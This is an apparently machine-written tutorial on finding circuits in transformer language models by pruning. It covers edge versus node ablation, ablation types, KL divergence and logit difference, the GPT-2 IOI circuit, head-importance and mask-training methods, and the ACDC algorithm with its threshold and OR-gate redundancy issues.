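# Finding circuits in language models by pruning edges, from attention heads to neurons

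## What is a circuit, and what does it mean to remove an edge?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Engineers choose its architecture, but training sets the numbers inside it, and nobody writes down the procedure that the trained network follows. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to recover that procedure from the trained network. They often study one behaviour at a time, picking something the model does reliably, such as finishing a sentence with the right name, and looking for the small part of the network responsible, which they call a circuit.

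The word "circuit" means little without a test for what counts as one. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit as a sparse part of the network that still recovers much of the full model's performance on the task. They deliberately make this definition depend on the method. Representing the network differently, or scoring it differently, may produce a different circuit.

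One way to find a circuit is pruning, which starts with the whole network and removes connections, keeping those whose removal changes the output. This requires knowing what a connection is, which is less obvious in a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, than in a diagram of neurons and wires.

### The transformer as a running sum

Most work on circuits uses GPT-2 Small, a 2019 OpenAI model with 117 million parameters and 12 layers. The model first turns each token into a vector, called its embedding. It then keeps one running vector per token position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from the stream and adds to it in two stages.

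Each layer starts with 12 attention heads, which move information between positions. A head computes a query vector at the position it is working on, and a key and a value at that position and every earlier one. It gives more weight to values whose keys match the query more closely, then writes the weighted mix of values into the stream at the query's position. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer comes next, an ordinary feed-forward network that works on each position separately. MLP layers are harder to interpret than attention heads. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks*, Sawant and Krejčí (2026) attribute this to the number of concepts an MLP layer has to represent with a limited number of neurons, which spreads each concept over many of them. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into logits, one raw score per token in its vocabulary, and then converts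 the logits into probabilities.

Each layer adds to the stream without overwriting it, so at any depth the stream equals the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its account of transformers on this fact. The heads within an attention layer also add their outputs separately. The usual presentation stacks the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix, but this is equivalent to giving each head its own matrix and summing the results. A head in layer 9 therefore reads the output of a head in layer 2 as directly as it reads the output of a head in layer 8. Multiplying one layer's output weights by a later layer's input weights gives what Elhage and colleagues call the "virtual weights" between the two layers.

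This is what licenses drawing an edge from any component to any later one. Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, write the output of component *i* as

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + y₁ + y₂ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

where y₀ is the embedding, each other y is the output of an earlier component, and fᵢ is whatever component *i* does with its input, including the rescaling that the model applies before each read. The function can be as nonlinear as it likes. Its input is still a plain sum, and each term of the sum is one edge. (Heads in the same layer run side by side, so no edge joins them.)

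To remove the edge j→i, one changes a single term:

yᵢ = fᵢ(y₀ + … + ỹⱼ + … + yᵢ₋₁)

Here ỹⱼ is the output that component *j* had on a different prompt, where the behaviour does not occur. The researcher runs the unmodified model on that prompt beforehand and stores the values. Every other component that reads from *j* still receives yⱼ. This experiment cannot be run on an ordinary transformer, because all its components read from one shared stream. The software instead has to keep a list of all earlier outputs and compute a separate sum for each component, which takes more memory.

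### Removing a node and removing an edge

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023) uses a graph with three nodes to illustrate the difference between removing a component and removing one of its connections. Component B feeds the output O both directly and through component A. Suppose B produces 2 on the prompt of interest and 0 on the other prompt, A triples its input from B, and O adds its two inputs.

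| What one removes | A produces | O produces |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 6 | 8 |
| node B (both its edges) | 0 | 0 |
| edge B→O | 6 | 6 |
| edge B→A | 0 | 2 |

Removing node B shows only that it matters. Removing its edges one at a time shows that most of its influence runs through A. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes a case where this extra detail changes the explanation. One component may affect the output only through a second, or it may affect the output directly while the second reads from it and just boosts or damps the first one's signal. We can distinguish these two arrangements by intervening on connections, but not by intervening on whole components.

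*Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues, 2023) uses a finer unit than the edge, the complete path from input to output. A network of two layers f₀ and f₁, each adding its output to the stream, computes f₁(f₀(x) + x) + f₀(x) + x. The input x occurs four times, once per path, and one can feed the other prompt into any of the four while leaving the rest unchanged. Sets of paths can express every claim that sets of nodes can, and more. But the number of paths grows exponentially with depth, as Conmy and colleagues point out, and each path requires part of a run of the model. Most pruning methods use edges as a compromise, since edges are finer than nodes and far fewer than paths.

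### What to put in place of a removed signal

Every component needs an input, so removing a signal means replacing it with another. The standard set-up uses a clean prompt, which elicits the behaviour, and a closely matched corrupted prompt, which changes the fact the behaviour depends on. For example, Heimersheim and Nanda pair "The Colosseum is in" with "The Louvre is in". Swapping signals between the runs on these two prompts identifies the components that process which landmark it is. It does not identify components that detect an English sentence or a question about a location, because those do the same thing on both prompts. If the Colosseum prompt were paired with an Italian sentence about the Colosseum, the experiment would instead identify components that process the language.

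The choice of corrupted prompt therefore determines which computation the circuit captures. The most studied behaviour in this literature is indirect object identification (IOI), such as completing "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" with "John". If the corrupted prompt swaps the roles, so that John gives the drink, the circuit contains the components that track which of the two names the model should output. If the corrupted prompt uses three unrelated names ("When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to"), no name is repeated, so the circuit also includes components that only detect repetition.

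Researchers call the replacement an ablation, and three kinds are in common use:

- **Zero ablation** puts a vector of zeros in place of the signal.
- **Mean ablation** puts in the signal's average over a set of prompts.
- **Resample ablation**, also called interchange, puts in the signal's value on another prompt, usually the corrupted one.

Say a head's output, measured along some direction, is 11 on the clean prompt, 9 on the corrupted one and 10 on average. Resampling changes it by 2, averaging by 1 and zeroing by 11. Nearly all of the change from zeroing has nothing to do with the behaviour. Later components may rely on the value staying around 10, and they can fail for that reason alone. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, found zero ablation noisy in practice and suspected this was why. They instead used averages over the three-name sentences,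 which keep the information that there is a name at this position but erase which name it is.

An average may also be a value that the component never produces. For example, a signal that is +1 half the time and −1 the other half has a mean of 0. Resampling avoids this by inserting a value from a real run. Conmy and colleagues credit this argument to earlier work by Chan and others, but say they preferred resampling because more interpretability projects had used it. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) provides some experimental support for the argument. It compares two ways of making the corrupted run: swapping a key word for a similar one, and adding random noise to the word's embedding. With noise, a head that earlier work had shown to help with IOI appeared to harm it. The head's usual attention pattern had largely disappeared, which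 suggests that the noise had broken the mechanism under study. Resampling does not fully solve the problem, because a run with half its edges corrupted still combines signals that no single prompt would produce together.

### Two measures of damage

After an ablation, we need to measure how much the model's output has changed. Two measures are common, and the same example works for both. Suppose that on the IOI prompt, the full model assigns a probability of 0.7 to "John", 0.2 to "Mary" and 0.1 to all other tokens combined. When we ablate everything outside a candidate circuit, these probabilities become 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, respectively.

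The KL divergence (after Kullback and Leibler) compares the whole distributions. For each outcome one takes the full model's probability times the logarithm of the ratio between the full model's probability and the circuit's, and adds up the results:

0.7 × ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.1) ≈ 0.236 − 0.139 + 0 = 0.097

It is zero when the distributions are identical and positive otherwise.

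The logit difference is the logit, or raw score, of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one. Because the model uses a softmax to turn logits into probabilities, this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two answers' probabilities. It is ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 1.25 for the full model and ln(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.22 for the circuit, so by this measure the circuit has lost most of the behaviour.

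Logit difference and KL divergence can disagree about how well a circuit matches the full model. Suppose a second circuit gives "John" 0.35, "Mary" 0.1 and everything else 0.55. Its logit difference is 1.25, exactly the same as the full model's, even though the full model gives only a tenth of the probability to other words. Its KL divergence is about 0.45, far worse than the first circuit's. Whether that counts against the circuit depends on the question, since someone who wants to know how the model chooses between two names may not care why it expects a name at all.

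Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the logit difference for exploring a model because contributions to the residual stream add up in it almost linearly. Probability lacks this property, since a component that raises a logit by 2 may raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. The logit difference can mislead, though, because some components work against the right answer, and leaving them out of a circuit raises its logit difference. A circuit that misses half of the helpful components and all of the harmful ones can therefore look complete. KL divergence penalises any departure from the full model's output, in either direction. Conmy and colleagues found it the more robust target across most of their tasks, though it also picks up variation unrelated to the behaviour.

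### The search problem

With these pieces in place, one can state the search precisely. Let G be the set of all edges in the graph and C a subset of them. Write p(G) for the full model's output on a clean prompt, and p(C) for its output on the same prompt when every edge outside C carries its corrupted value. The task is then to

find the smallest C ⊆ G such that the average of D(p(G), p(C)) over all prompt pairs is at most ε

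where D is a measure such as KL divergence and ε a tolerance that the researcher picks. Bhaskar and colleagues state the mirror image: fix the share of edges to remove, and minimise D. Either way the result is a trade-off between size and accuracy, and researchers usually vary the setting and plot the whole curve.

Checking every subset of edges is infeasible. Each edge is either kept or removed, so a graph with n edges has 2ⁿ subsets. The graph with nodes A, B and O has three edges and 8 subsets. A two-layer toy transformer that Conmy and colleagues studied has 305 edges and nearly 10⁹² subsets. Their version of the graph for GPT-2 Small has 32,923 edges, and the number of subsets has 9,911 digits.

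Ablating each edge once, on its own, is a shortcut that fails when edges are redundant. If two edges carry the same information and the component that reads them needs only one, removing either has no effect, so the test discards both and the behaviour collapses. Restoring clean signals to a corrupted run, one at a time, catches such pairs but misses cases where a component needs both signals at once. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) measures what interventions on single sites miss in an idealised case, where the effects of several sites in the network combine through polynomials of up to third degree and simple affine maps connect the sites. These interventions cannot detect 30 per cent of the dimensions of that class of interactions when there are two sites, and 71.4 per cent when there are five. Any workable method has to use approximations to handle both these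 interactions and the size of the search.

### The standard tasks

Papers throughout the literature use the same few behaviours as test cases. These behaviours have short answers, corrupted prompts for them are easy to make, and researchers had already worked out circuits for most of them by hand.

| Task | Clean prompt | Expected output | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to" | "John" | the same sentence with three unrelated names |
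| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" | any number from 18 to 99 | a start year ending in 01, which rules out almost nothing |
| Docstring | a Python function and the start of its documentation, up to the next ":param" | the next argument in the function's definition | the same text with random argument names |
| Gendered pronouns | "So Sarah is a really nice person, isn't" | "she" | "That person is a really great friend, isn't" |
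| Tracr, proportion | the list a, x, b, x | 0, 0.5, 0.33, 0.5 (the share of x so far) | another list |
| Tracr, reverse | the list 0, 3, 2, 1 | 1, 2, 3, 0 | another list |

Researchers normally use the logit difference for IOI, Docstring and the pronoun task. Greater-Than has many right answers, so they add up the probability on all the numbers above 17 and subtract the probability on the rest. The Docstring circuit is from a small model with four attention layers and no MLPs; the other natural-language tasks in the table run on GPT-2 Small.

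Tracr is a compiler that takes a program written in a small language called RASP and produces the weights of a transformer that executes it. Since we know the program, we also know the circuit, and can tell for certain whether a method's answer is right. For the language tasks, we can only compare the answer with an earlier researcher's reconstruction of the circuit, which may contain errors. However, success on the Tracr models is weak evidence about trained networks, because the compiled circuits for the proportion and reversal tasks have just 10 and 15 edges, and their weights didn't come from training.

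### The IOI circuit, found by hand

Later methods most often try to match the IOI circuit found by Wang and colleagues. Across 100,000 IOI sentences, GPT-2 Small scored the right name above the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this performance to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads, which they sorted into seven classes. Heads are labelled by layer and then head number, both counted from zero, so 9.6 is head 6 in layer 9.

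| Class | Heads | Where they act in the example sentence | What they do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | at "went", looking back to the first "Mary" | record that "Mary" came just before |
| Duplicate-token | 0.1, 0.10, 3.0 | at the second "Mary", looking back to the first | signal that the name has occurred before, and where |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9, 6.9 | at the second "Mary", looking back to "went" | supply the same signal by another route |
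| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | at the final "to", looking back to the second "Mary" | turn the name movers away from "Mary" |
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | at the final "to", looking back to "John" | copy "John" to the output |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | at the final "to", looking back to "John" | lower the score of "John" |
| Backup name mover | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 10.2, 10.6, 10.10, 11.2, 11.9 | mostly at the final "to" | take over when the name movers are gone |

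The table follows the order in which information flows. The discovery ran the other way, from the output back. Wang and colleagues took each head in turn, replaced its output with the one from the matching three-name sentence, and let the change reach only a chosen receiver while they held all other heads at their original values. This is path patching in its first form. (The connections it tests are a little looser than the edges defined above, since the change may pass through MLP layers on its way.)

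When the logits were the receiver, only a few heads in the last layers had a large effect. The name movers put an average of 59 per cent of their attention on the right name and appeared to copy whatever they attended to. To check this, the researchers passed names directly through the weights that determine what a head writes. For the name movers, the same name was among the top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

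Wang and colleagues next asked why the name movers attend to "John" rather than "Mary". Taking the name movers' queries as the receiver, they found the four S-inhibition heads. Ablating the contribution of these heads shifts attention back towards the repeated name. The heads could be sending the name to avoid or its position, so the researchers built sentences that scrambled one and kept the other. Both affect the output, but inverting the position signal changed the logit difference more than twice as much as inverting the name. The heads pass along something like a pointer to the first "Mary". The researchers traced this pointer back to the duplicate-token and induction heads, and found that the induction heads depend on the previous-token heads.

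When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, although they had expected the behaviour to break. Backup heads, which had contributed little until then, took over the copying. This is the redundancy problem from the search above in a real model. It also means that the circuit one finds depends on what one has already removed.

The 26 heads in the circuit reach 87 per cent of the full model's logit difference when every other head is ablated and all the MLP layers are left in place. Ablating every MLP layer after the first makes the model prefer the wrong name, so "26 of 144 heads" is the share of attention heads that the task requires, not the share of the whole network.

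Conmy and colleagues later reviewed this study and several like it, and found a common routine. Researchers choose a behaviour, a set of prompts and a measure, and decide how finely to divide the network. They then patch repeatedly until they have discarded as much as they can, and finally work out what the remaining parts do. Patching takes the most labour and the least insight, and it still leaves details unspecified. Wang and colleagues, for example, had identified heads and the links between classes of heads, but not the individual edges. To get a reference circuit made of edges, Conmy and colleagues had to connect every member of one class to every member of the next, which produced 1,041 edges, some of which surely do nothing. They automated the patching with an algorithm, ACDC, which tests the edges one by one from the output backwards. People still had to work out what the remaining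 heads did.

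## How far does pruning whole attention heads get?

Several years before ACDC, researchers were automatically removing parts of transformers, usually whole attention heads, and usually to make the model smaller and faster. Conmy and colleagues later adapted two of these methods to find circuits and ran them alongside ACDC.

### Ranking heads by gradient

Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, asked how many heads a trained model needs. They studied an English-to-French translation model with 16 heads in each attention layer, and BERT, a 2018 Google model that reads a whole passage at once. They trained BERT further to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT has 12 layers of 12 heads, like GPT-2 Small.

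"Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?" multiplied each head's output by a gate, ξ, set to 1 to keep the head or 0 to remove it (zero ablation). In the part of the translation model that reads the English sentence, removing one head at a time caused a statistically significant change in translation quality for only 8 of 96 heads. Removing any one of four of those 8 heads improved the translations.

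Closing gates singly does not show which heads one can remove together, and there are too many combinations to try. Michel and colleagues therefore gave each head an importance score:

I = average over examples of |∂L/∂ξ|

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on an example, and the derivative is the rate at which the loss changes as the gate begins to close. By the chain rule, the derivative equals the dot product of the head's output with the gradient of the loss with respect to that output, so one forward and one backward pass give the scores of all heads on an example. Taking absolute values prevents positive and negative derivatives from canceling when they are averaged. If the derivative is 3 on one example and −3 on another, a plain average would be 0 and the head would seem unimportant, while the average of the absolute values is 3.

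After rescaling the scores within each layer, they removed the lowest-ranked heads first, 10 per cent of the total at a time. The translation model could lose 20 per cent of its heads, and BERT 40 per cent, before performance noticeably suffered. On some other tasks BERT could lose 50 or 60 per cent. Past those points performance fell sharply. The translation model depended most on the heads that connect the translation to the English sentence. It broke down when it lost more than 60 per cent of them, but could still translate reasonably well after losing 80 per cent of the heads in either of its other two kinds of attention.

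*Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) offers one reason why models can spare so many heads. In versions of Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, some heads direct most of their attention to the marker at the start of the text. Removing any one of these heads barely changes the model's accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam.

The gradient score is computed with all the model's gates open, so it can undervalue heads like the backup name movers in the IOI circuit. *Greedy-Gnorm* (2026) argues more generally that removing a head changes the gradients and makes old scores stale, so its method recomputes the scores after each removal.

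Michel and colleagues wanted to make models more efficient. With half its heads removed, BERT processed 17.5 per cent more examples per second in batches of 16 or 64, but only 1.9 per cent more when it processed them one at a time. Researchers still use their score for this purpose. *Entropy Meets Importance* (2025), for example, combines it with a measure of how widely each head spreads its attention.

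### Training the gates

One can also train all the gates together, with a penalty for each gate that stays open, instead of ranking heads separately. *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention* (Voita, Talbot and colleagues, 2019) did this for an English–Russian translation model with 48 heads in its encoder, the part that reads the source sentence. Removing 38 of those heads lowered the model's BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality from 0 to 100, by only 0.15 points.

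Before pruning, they had found heads that attend to the neighbouring word, heads that follow a grammatical relation (from a verb to its subject, say) and a head that attends to the rarest word in the sentence. A model pruned to 17 heads still had all three kinds, and pruning removed the heads with clear positional or grammatical roles last.

That comes closer to an explanation, but Voita and colleagues kept training the encoder's weights while the gates closed. The surviving heads may have learned to do what the removed ones did, so they may not be the heads the original model relied on. *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) finds that earlier studies that held the other heads fixed mostly found no strong link between a head's importance and whether its attention pattern made sense to people, whereas studies that let the other heads adapt tended to end up with interpretable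 ones. But letting them adapt doesn't guarantee interpretable heads. In *When BERT Plays the Lottery, All Tickets Are Winning*, Prasanna, Rogers and Rumshisky (2020) found that the good subnetworks of BERT were unstable, and that meaningful attention patterns did not explain their success. They also found that even the worst subnetworks trained well afterwards.

Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021), in *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*, froze the model's weights and trained only the masks and a classification layer on top. They wanted to improve on probes, which are small classifiers trained on a model's internal vectors to test whether the vectors encode some property, such as each word's part of speech. A powerful probe may learn the task by itself, and then its success is no evidence about the model. Subnetwork Probing instead searches for a part of the model that can already do the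 task when the rest is set to zero.

Each unit gets a mask Z that multiplies its weights. The unit can be a single weight, a neuron or a whole weight matrix, and Cao and colleagues mostly used neurons. During training they draw the mask at random:

S = σ((log(u/(1 − u)) + θ)/β)

Z = 1.2 × S − 0.1, cut off at 0 and 1

Here u is a fresh random number between 0 and 1, θ is the value that training adjusts, β is a constant, and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. An S below 1/12 switches the unit off completely, and an S above 11/12 leaves it fully on. The values in between give gradient descent a slope to follow, which a plain on-off switch would not. Training then minimises

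task loss + λ × (average probability that a mask is above zero)

and a larger λ gives a smaller subnetwork.

Cao and colleagues found that subnetworks of BERT scored higher than a conventional probe on all three tasks they tried. The gap was widest in parsing the grammatical structure of sentences, where the subnetwork scored 86.9 and the probe 76.7. Training a mask can also produce a capability that the model lacked, so they repeated the test on a BERT with all its weights randomised. The subnetwork's parsing score fell to 39.8, slightly below the probe's 42.8. Its score for tagging parts of speech fell only from 93.4 to 71.5, so a mask alone can score fairly well on an easy task.

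### From compression to circuits

Zero is the natural replacement for a head's output if the goal is a smaller model, because an engineer can delete a head that always outputs zero, though the model shrinks only once the head is deleted. In *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software package for finding and using circuits, the pruning function sets heads to zero but leaves the weight matrices at their old size, and a separate export step cuts them down. Resample ablation can't save memory or computation, because it requires a second run of the model on the corrupted prompt.

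Compression and circuit finding can also call for keeping different heads. Removing a harmful head helps compression, but an IOI circuit that omits the negative name movers misdescribes the model. Compression also has to preserve what the model does on ordinary text, while a circuit covers one behaviour. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), which heads GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models could lose depended on whether the test was predicting Wikipedia text or guessing the last word of a passage. The choice of heads also matters a great deal. Removing 471 of GPT-2 XL's 1,200 heads at random raised its perplexity (a measure of prediction error) on the Wikipedia text from 10.08 to 146.82.

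Conmy and colleagues changed both older methods to suit circuit finding. In Subnetwork Probing, they dropped the probe, since a language model already produces next-token predictions that one can compare directly. They replaced the loss, which measures error against the right label, with the KL divergence from the full model's output, so that the subnetwork has to reproduce the model's behaviour, mistakes included. And they let the mask m slide between clean and corrupted activations instead of between clean and zero:

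m × (output on the clean prompt) + (1 − m) × (output on the corrupted prompt)

At the end of training they rounded every mask to 0 or 1.

The importance score of Michel and colleagues needed a similar change. For a component with output C, it became

I = average over prompt pairs of |(C(clean) − C(corrupted)) · ∂F/∂C|

where F is a measure of the behaviour, such as the logit difference, in place of the training loss. Take the head from the ablation example in the previous section, with an output of 11 on the clean prompt and 9 on the corrupted one, and suppose the gradient is 0.5. Its original score would be 5.5, and its adapted score is 1. Conmy and colleagues also scored MLP layers and the separate query, key and value inputs of each head.

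With these changes, the older methods can be used to answer the right question, but they still produce a list of components. The next section compares these lists with ACDC's circuits.

### The same heads under two wirings

A small example shows what such a list leaves out. Heads A and B are in an early layer, and heads C and D are in a later one. A and B each output 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted prompt. C and D each copy the output of one early head, and the model's output is C × D, so the behaviour needs both. In the first wiring, C copies A and D copies B. In the second, C copies B and D copies A.

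| What one removes | Output when C copies A and D copies B | Output when C copies B and D copies A |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | 1 |
| any head, or any combination of heads | 0 | 0 |
| edge A→C | 0 | 1 |
| edge A→D | 1 | 0 |

No experiment that removes whole heads can distinguish the two models. The adapted importance score is 1 for every head in both, and a trained mask has to keep all four heads in both. But the models need different explanations. If A detects that a name has occurred twice and B detects where it first occurred, then C passes on the repetition under one wiring and the position under the other. Removing a single edge shows which wiring a model has.

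A list of heads must be turned into edges before it can be compared with a circuit made of edges. Because the list doesn't specify the wiring, the only option is to include every possible edge. With the input and output added, the four heads have 13 possible edges: 5 from the input, 4 from early heads to later heads, and 4 from the heads to the output. Each wiring uses only 6 of them. Conmy and colleagues counted edges this way for both of the methods they adapted, which is one reason they also scored all the methods on components alone.

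The inflation gets worse as circuits grow, because the number of possible connections rises roughly with the square of the number of heads. The Docstring circuit, which researchers found by hand, has eight heads, and Conmy and colleagues counted 464 of the model's 1,377 edges in it when every connection between those heads is kept. The wiring its discoverers proposed has only 37 edges and omits two of the eight heads, which turned out to be irrelevant on these prompts. Some of the extra edges do contribute, since the KL divergence from the full model is 0.83 with all 464 and 1.1 with the 37. But the 37 edges are much more useful than the 464 for understanding how the model finds the next argument name. Bhaskar and colleagues consider subgraphs from component pruning typically too coarse to explain a computation, so they train masks on edges instead.

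### What a list of heads is good for

A list of heads is quick to produce and narrows down where to look. In *Causal Head Gating*, Nam, Conklin and colleagues (2025) fitted one gate per head in Llama 3 models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, which takes minutes and needs no corrupted prompts. They fitted the gates once with a push towards staying open and once with a push towards closing. A head helps with the task if its gate stays open both times, interferes if its gate closes both times, and is irrelevant if its gate follows the push. About 26 per cent of heads helped with questions about syntax, compared with 53 per cent for mathematics, so the method gives a quick indication of how widely a task is spread across a model's heads. It is less reliable about individual heads: across ten random seeds, around 70 per cent of heads helped with syntax in at least one run, but at most 1.5 per cent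 did so in every run.

Researchers also use component lists to compare behaviours. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026) ranks the heads and MLPs of protein models, which learn from sequences of amino acids much as language models learn from text. It adds components from the top of the ranking until the circuit reaches 85 per cent faithfulness, then checks how far the circuits for different kinds of repeated sequence overlap. This comparison doesn't require knowing how the components are connected. Later work on node masks, such as *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025), extends the masks down to single neurons.

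A list of heads can also serve as a first cut before a slower search. Andersen, Rudman and colleagues (2025), in *APP*, tested this with FLAP, a compression method that scores heads from their weights and activations. FLAP was poor at finding circuits. For the pronoun task in GPT-2 Small, it had to keep 87 heads to come close to the performance of a 5-head circuit from automated path patching. It often discarded heads that become active only on particular inputs, which are the ones a circuit most needs. Scoring each head on the difference between its clean and corrupted activations brought the number down to 38. This new score misses heads that the task requires but that behave the same on both prompts, so Andersen and colleagues kept every head that either version selected and ran path patching on those.

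This first cut removed 56 per cent of the heads on average and reduced the computation by 60 to 93 per cent. However, path patching can never recover a head that the first cut removed. For IOI in GPT-2 Large, path patching on the whole model found 193 heads that restored 93 per cent of the logit difference. After the first cut, it found 92 of those heads, which restored 68 per cent.

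## How does ACDC prune a model edge by edge?

ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery) follows the routine that Conmy and colleagues found in earlier manual studies, but tests single edges. The researcher supplies the graph, a set of clean and corrupted prompts, and a threshold τ (tau), a positive number that limits how much damage removing a single edge may do.

### The algorithm

Let G be the full graph and H the part of it that remains at a given step. To evaluate H, ACDC runs the model with every edge outside H set to its corrupted value. D(G‖H) is the KL divergence of H's output from the full model's, averaged over the prompts. ACDC works as follows.

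1. Set H equal to G.
2. Sort the nodes so that the output comes first and every node comes before the nodes that feed it.
3. Take the next node v in this order.
4. Take the next node w that feeds v.
5. Remove the edge w→v from H for the moment, and call the result H′.
6. Compute D(G‖H′) − D(G‖H). If this increase is below τ, H′ replaces H and the edge stays out for good. Otherwise the edge goes back in.
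7. Repeat from step 4 until v has no untested inputs, then from step 3 until no nodes are left. The circuit is what remains of H.

The three-node graph from earlier can serve as an example: B's signal, 2 when clean and 0 when corrupted, reaches the output O directly and, tripled, through A, which makes 8. As the output is a single number, its distance from 8 can stand in for the KL divergence. With τ = 3, the search goes like this:

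| Edge tested | Output without it | Distance from 8, before and after | Increase | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A→O | 2 | 0, 6 | 6 | keep |
| B→O | 6 | 0, 2 | 2 | remove |
| B→A | 0 | 2, 8 | 6 | keep |

The circuit is B→A→O, with an output of 6. Removing B→A from the intact graph would have left an output of 2, but here it leaves 0 because ACDC has already removed B→O. ACDC tests each edge on the graph that remains after its earlier decisions.

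Working backwards from the output lets ACDC skip some tests. By the time it reaches a node, it has already determined which of the node's outgoing edges to keep. If it has kept none, nothing that enters the node can affect the output, so ACDC can remove the incoming edges without testing them.

ACDC does not specify the order in which to test a node's inputs. Conmy and colleagues normally go from later layers to earlier ones, and from higher head numbers to lower ones. They made an exception for induction, the task of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text, such as completing "Durs" with "ley" after an earlier "Dursley". Testing the heads in increasing order worked better on that task.

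### What the threshold controls

The threshold limits the damage of each removal, and the damage can add up. D(G‖H) starts at zero, because H starts out equal to G, and each removal adds less than τ. After k removals, then,

D(G‖H) < k × τ

and nothing stricter holds in general. In the three-node graph with τ = 7, ACDC removes A→O (an increase of 6), then B→O (2), then B→A (0). No edges are left, and the distance from the full model's output is 8, which is more than τ.

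For a real model, this guarantee is too loose to be much use. One IOI run on GPT-2 Small used τ = 0.00398 and removed 32,480 edges, so the formula only guarantees a KL divergence below about 129. Actual values are far lower, because most edges do almost nothing and removing some of them even brings the output closer to the full model's. Bayat Makou and colleagues found this gap between the guarantee and the actual values when they ran ACDC on five models from the openly available Pythia family, using a task that involves copying a token from an earlier occurrence of the same sequence.

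| Pythia model | Edges in the graph | τ | Edges kept | k × τ | KL divergence reached on held-out prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 1,324 | 0.00158 | 32.9% | 1.4 | 0.24 |
| 160M | 11,467 | 0.000631 | 12.2% | 6.4 | 0.28 |
| 410M | 80,581 | 0.000251 | 4.3% | 19 | 0.29 |
| 1B | 10,009 | 0.00158 | 9.4% | 14 | 0.48 |
| 1.4B | 80,581 | 0.000631 | 2.6% | 50 | 0.50 |

The original ACDC removes an edge if doing so increases the divergence by less than τ, but the formula printed by Bayat Makou and colleagues requires the total divergence after the removal to be below τ. This rule is much stricter and would produce circuits with a total divergence below τ. Their circuits had totals of 150 to 1,150 times τ, so their software almost certainly compared increases.

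Since τ doesn't determine the final divergence, a researcher can't work out the right value in advance. Bayat Makou and colleagues tried 11 values between 0.01 and 0.000001 for each model. They discarded any value if another one gave both a smaller circuit and a lower divergence, and picked from the rest. Moving one step up or down from the chosen value changed the circuit's size by a factor of two or three.

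### Redundant inputs

ACDC never reconsiders a decision, which causes trouble when a component has two inputs and needs only one. Conmy and colleagues demonstrate this with an OR gate, a unit that outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. They built the gate into a transformer with a single layer and two attention heads. The heads output a and b, both equal to 1, and the MLP layer computes

y = 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b)

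where ReLU leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative ones into 0. With both heads intact, y = 1 − ReLU(−1) = 1.

Suppose ACDC uses zero ablation and tests head a first. Then y = 1 − ReLU(1 − 0 − 1) = 1, so the output has not changed and ACDC permanently removes a. When it then tests b, both inputs are 0 and y = 1 − ReLU(1) = 0, so b stays. If ACDC tests b first, the same arithmetic removes b and keeps a. The circuit therefore contains only one of the two heads, and which one depends on the search order.

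An AND gate, which needs both inputs, causes no such problem. It computes y = ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 when both heads are intact. Setting either head to zero gives ReLU(0) = 0, so ACDC keeps both, whichever it tests first.

The older methods did no better on the OR gate. Head importance found neither head, and Subnetwork Probing found one, along with several irrelevant nodes.

A slightly larger gate shows that ACDC can also miss the smallest circuit. Suppose the gate outputs 1 if a is 1 or if b and c are both 1, and suppose all three inputs are 1. If ACDC tests a first, it removes a and must then keep both b and c. If it tests b and c first, it removes both and keeps only a. Both results are minimal in the weak sense that no remaining edge can be removed, but the first is twice the size of the second. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) bases its guarantees of minimality on circuit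 monotonicity, which roughly means that adding edges to a circuit that passes the test never makes it fail. Language models don't necessarily have this property. For example, adding a negative name mover to an IOI circuit may make its output worse.

OR redundancy appears to be common in GPT-2 Small. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) look for it by adding a reverse test, which starts from the corrupted run and restores the clean signal on one edge. This test reveals both inputs of an OR gate but, on its own, would miss one input of an AND gate. The combined method adds the changes from both tests and compares the sum with τ.

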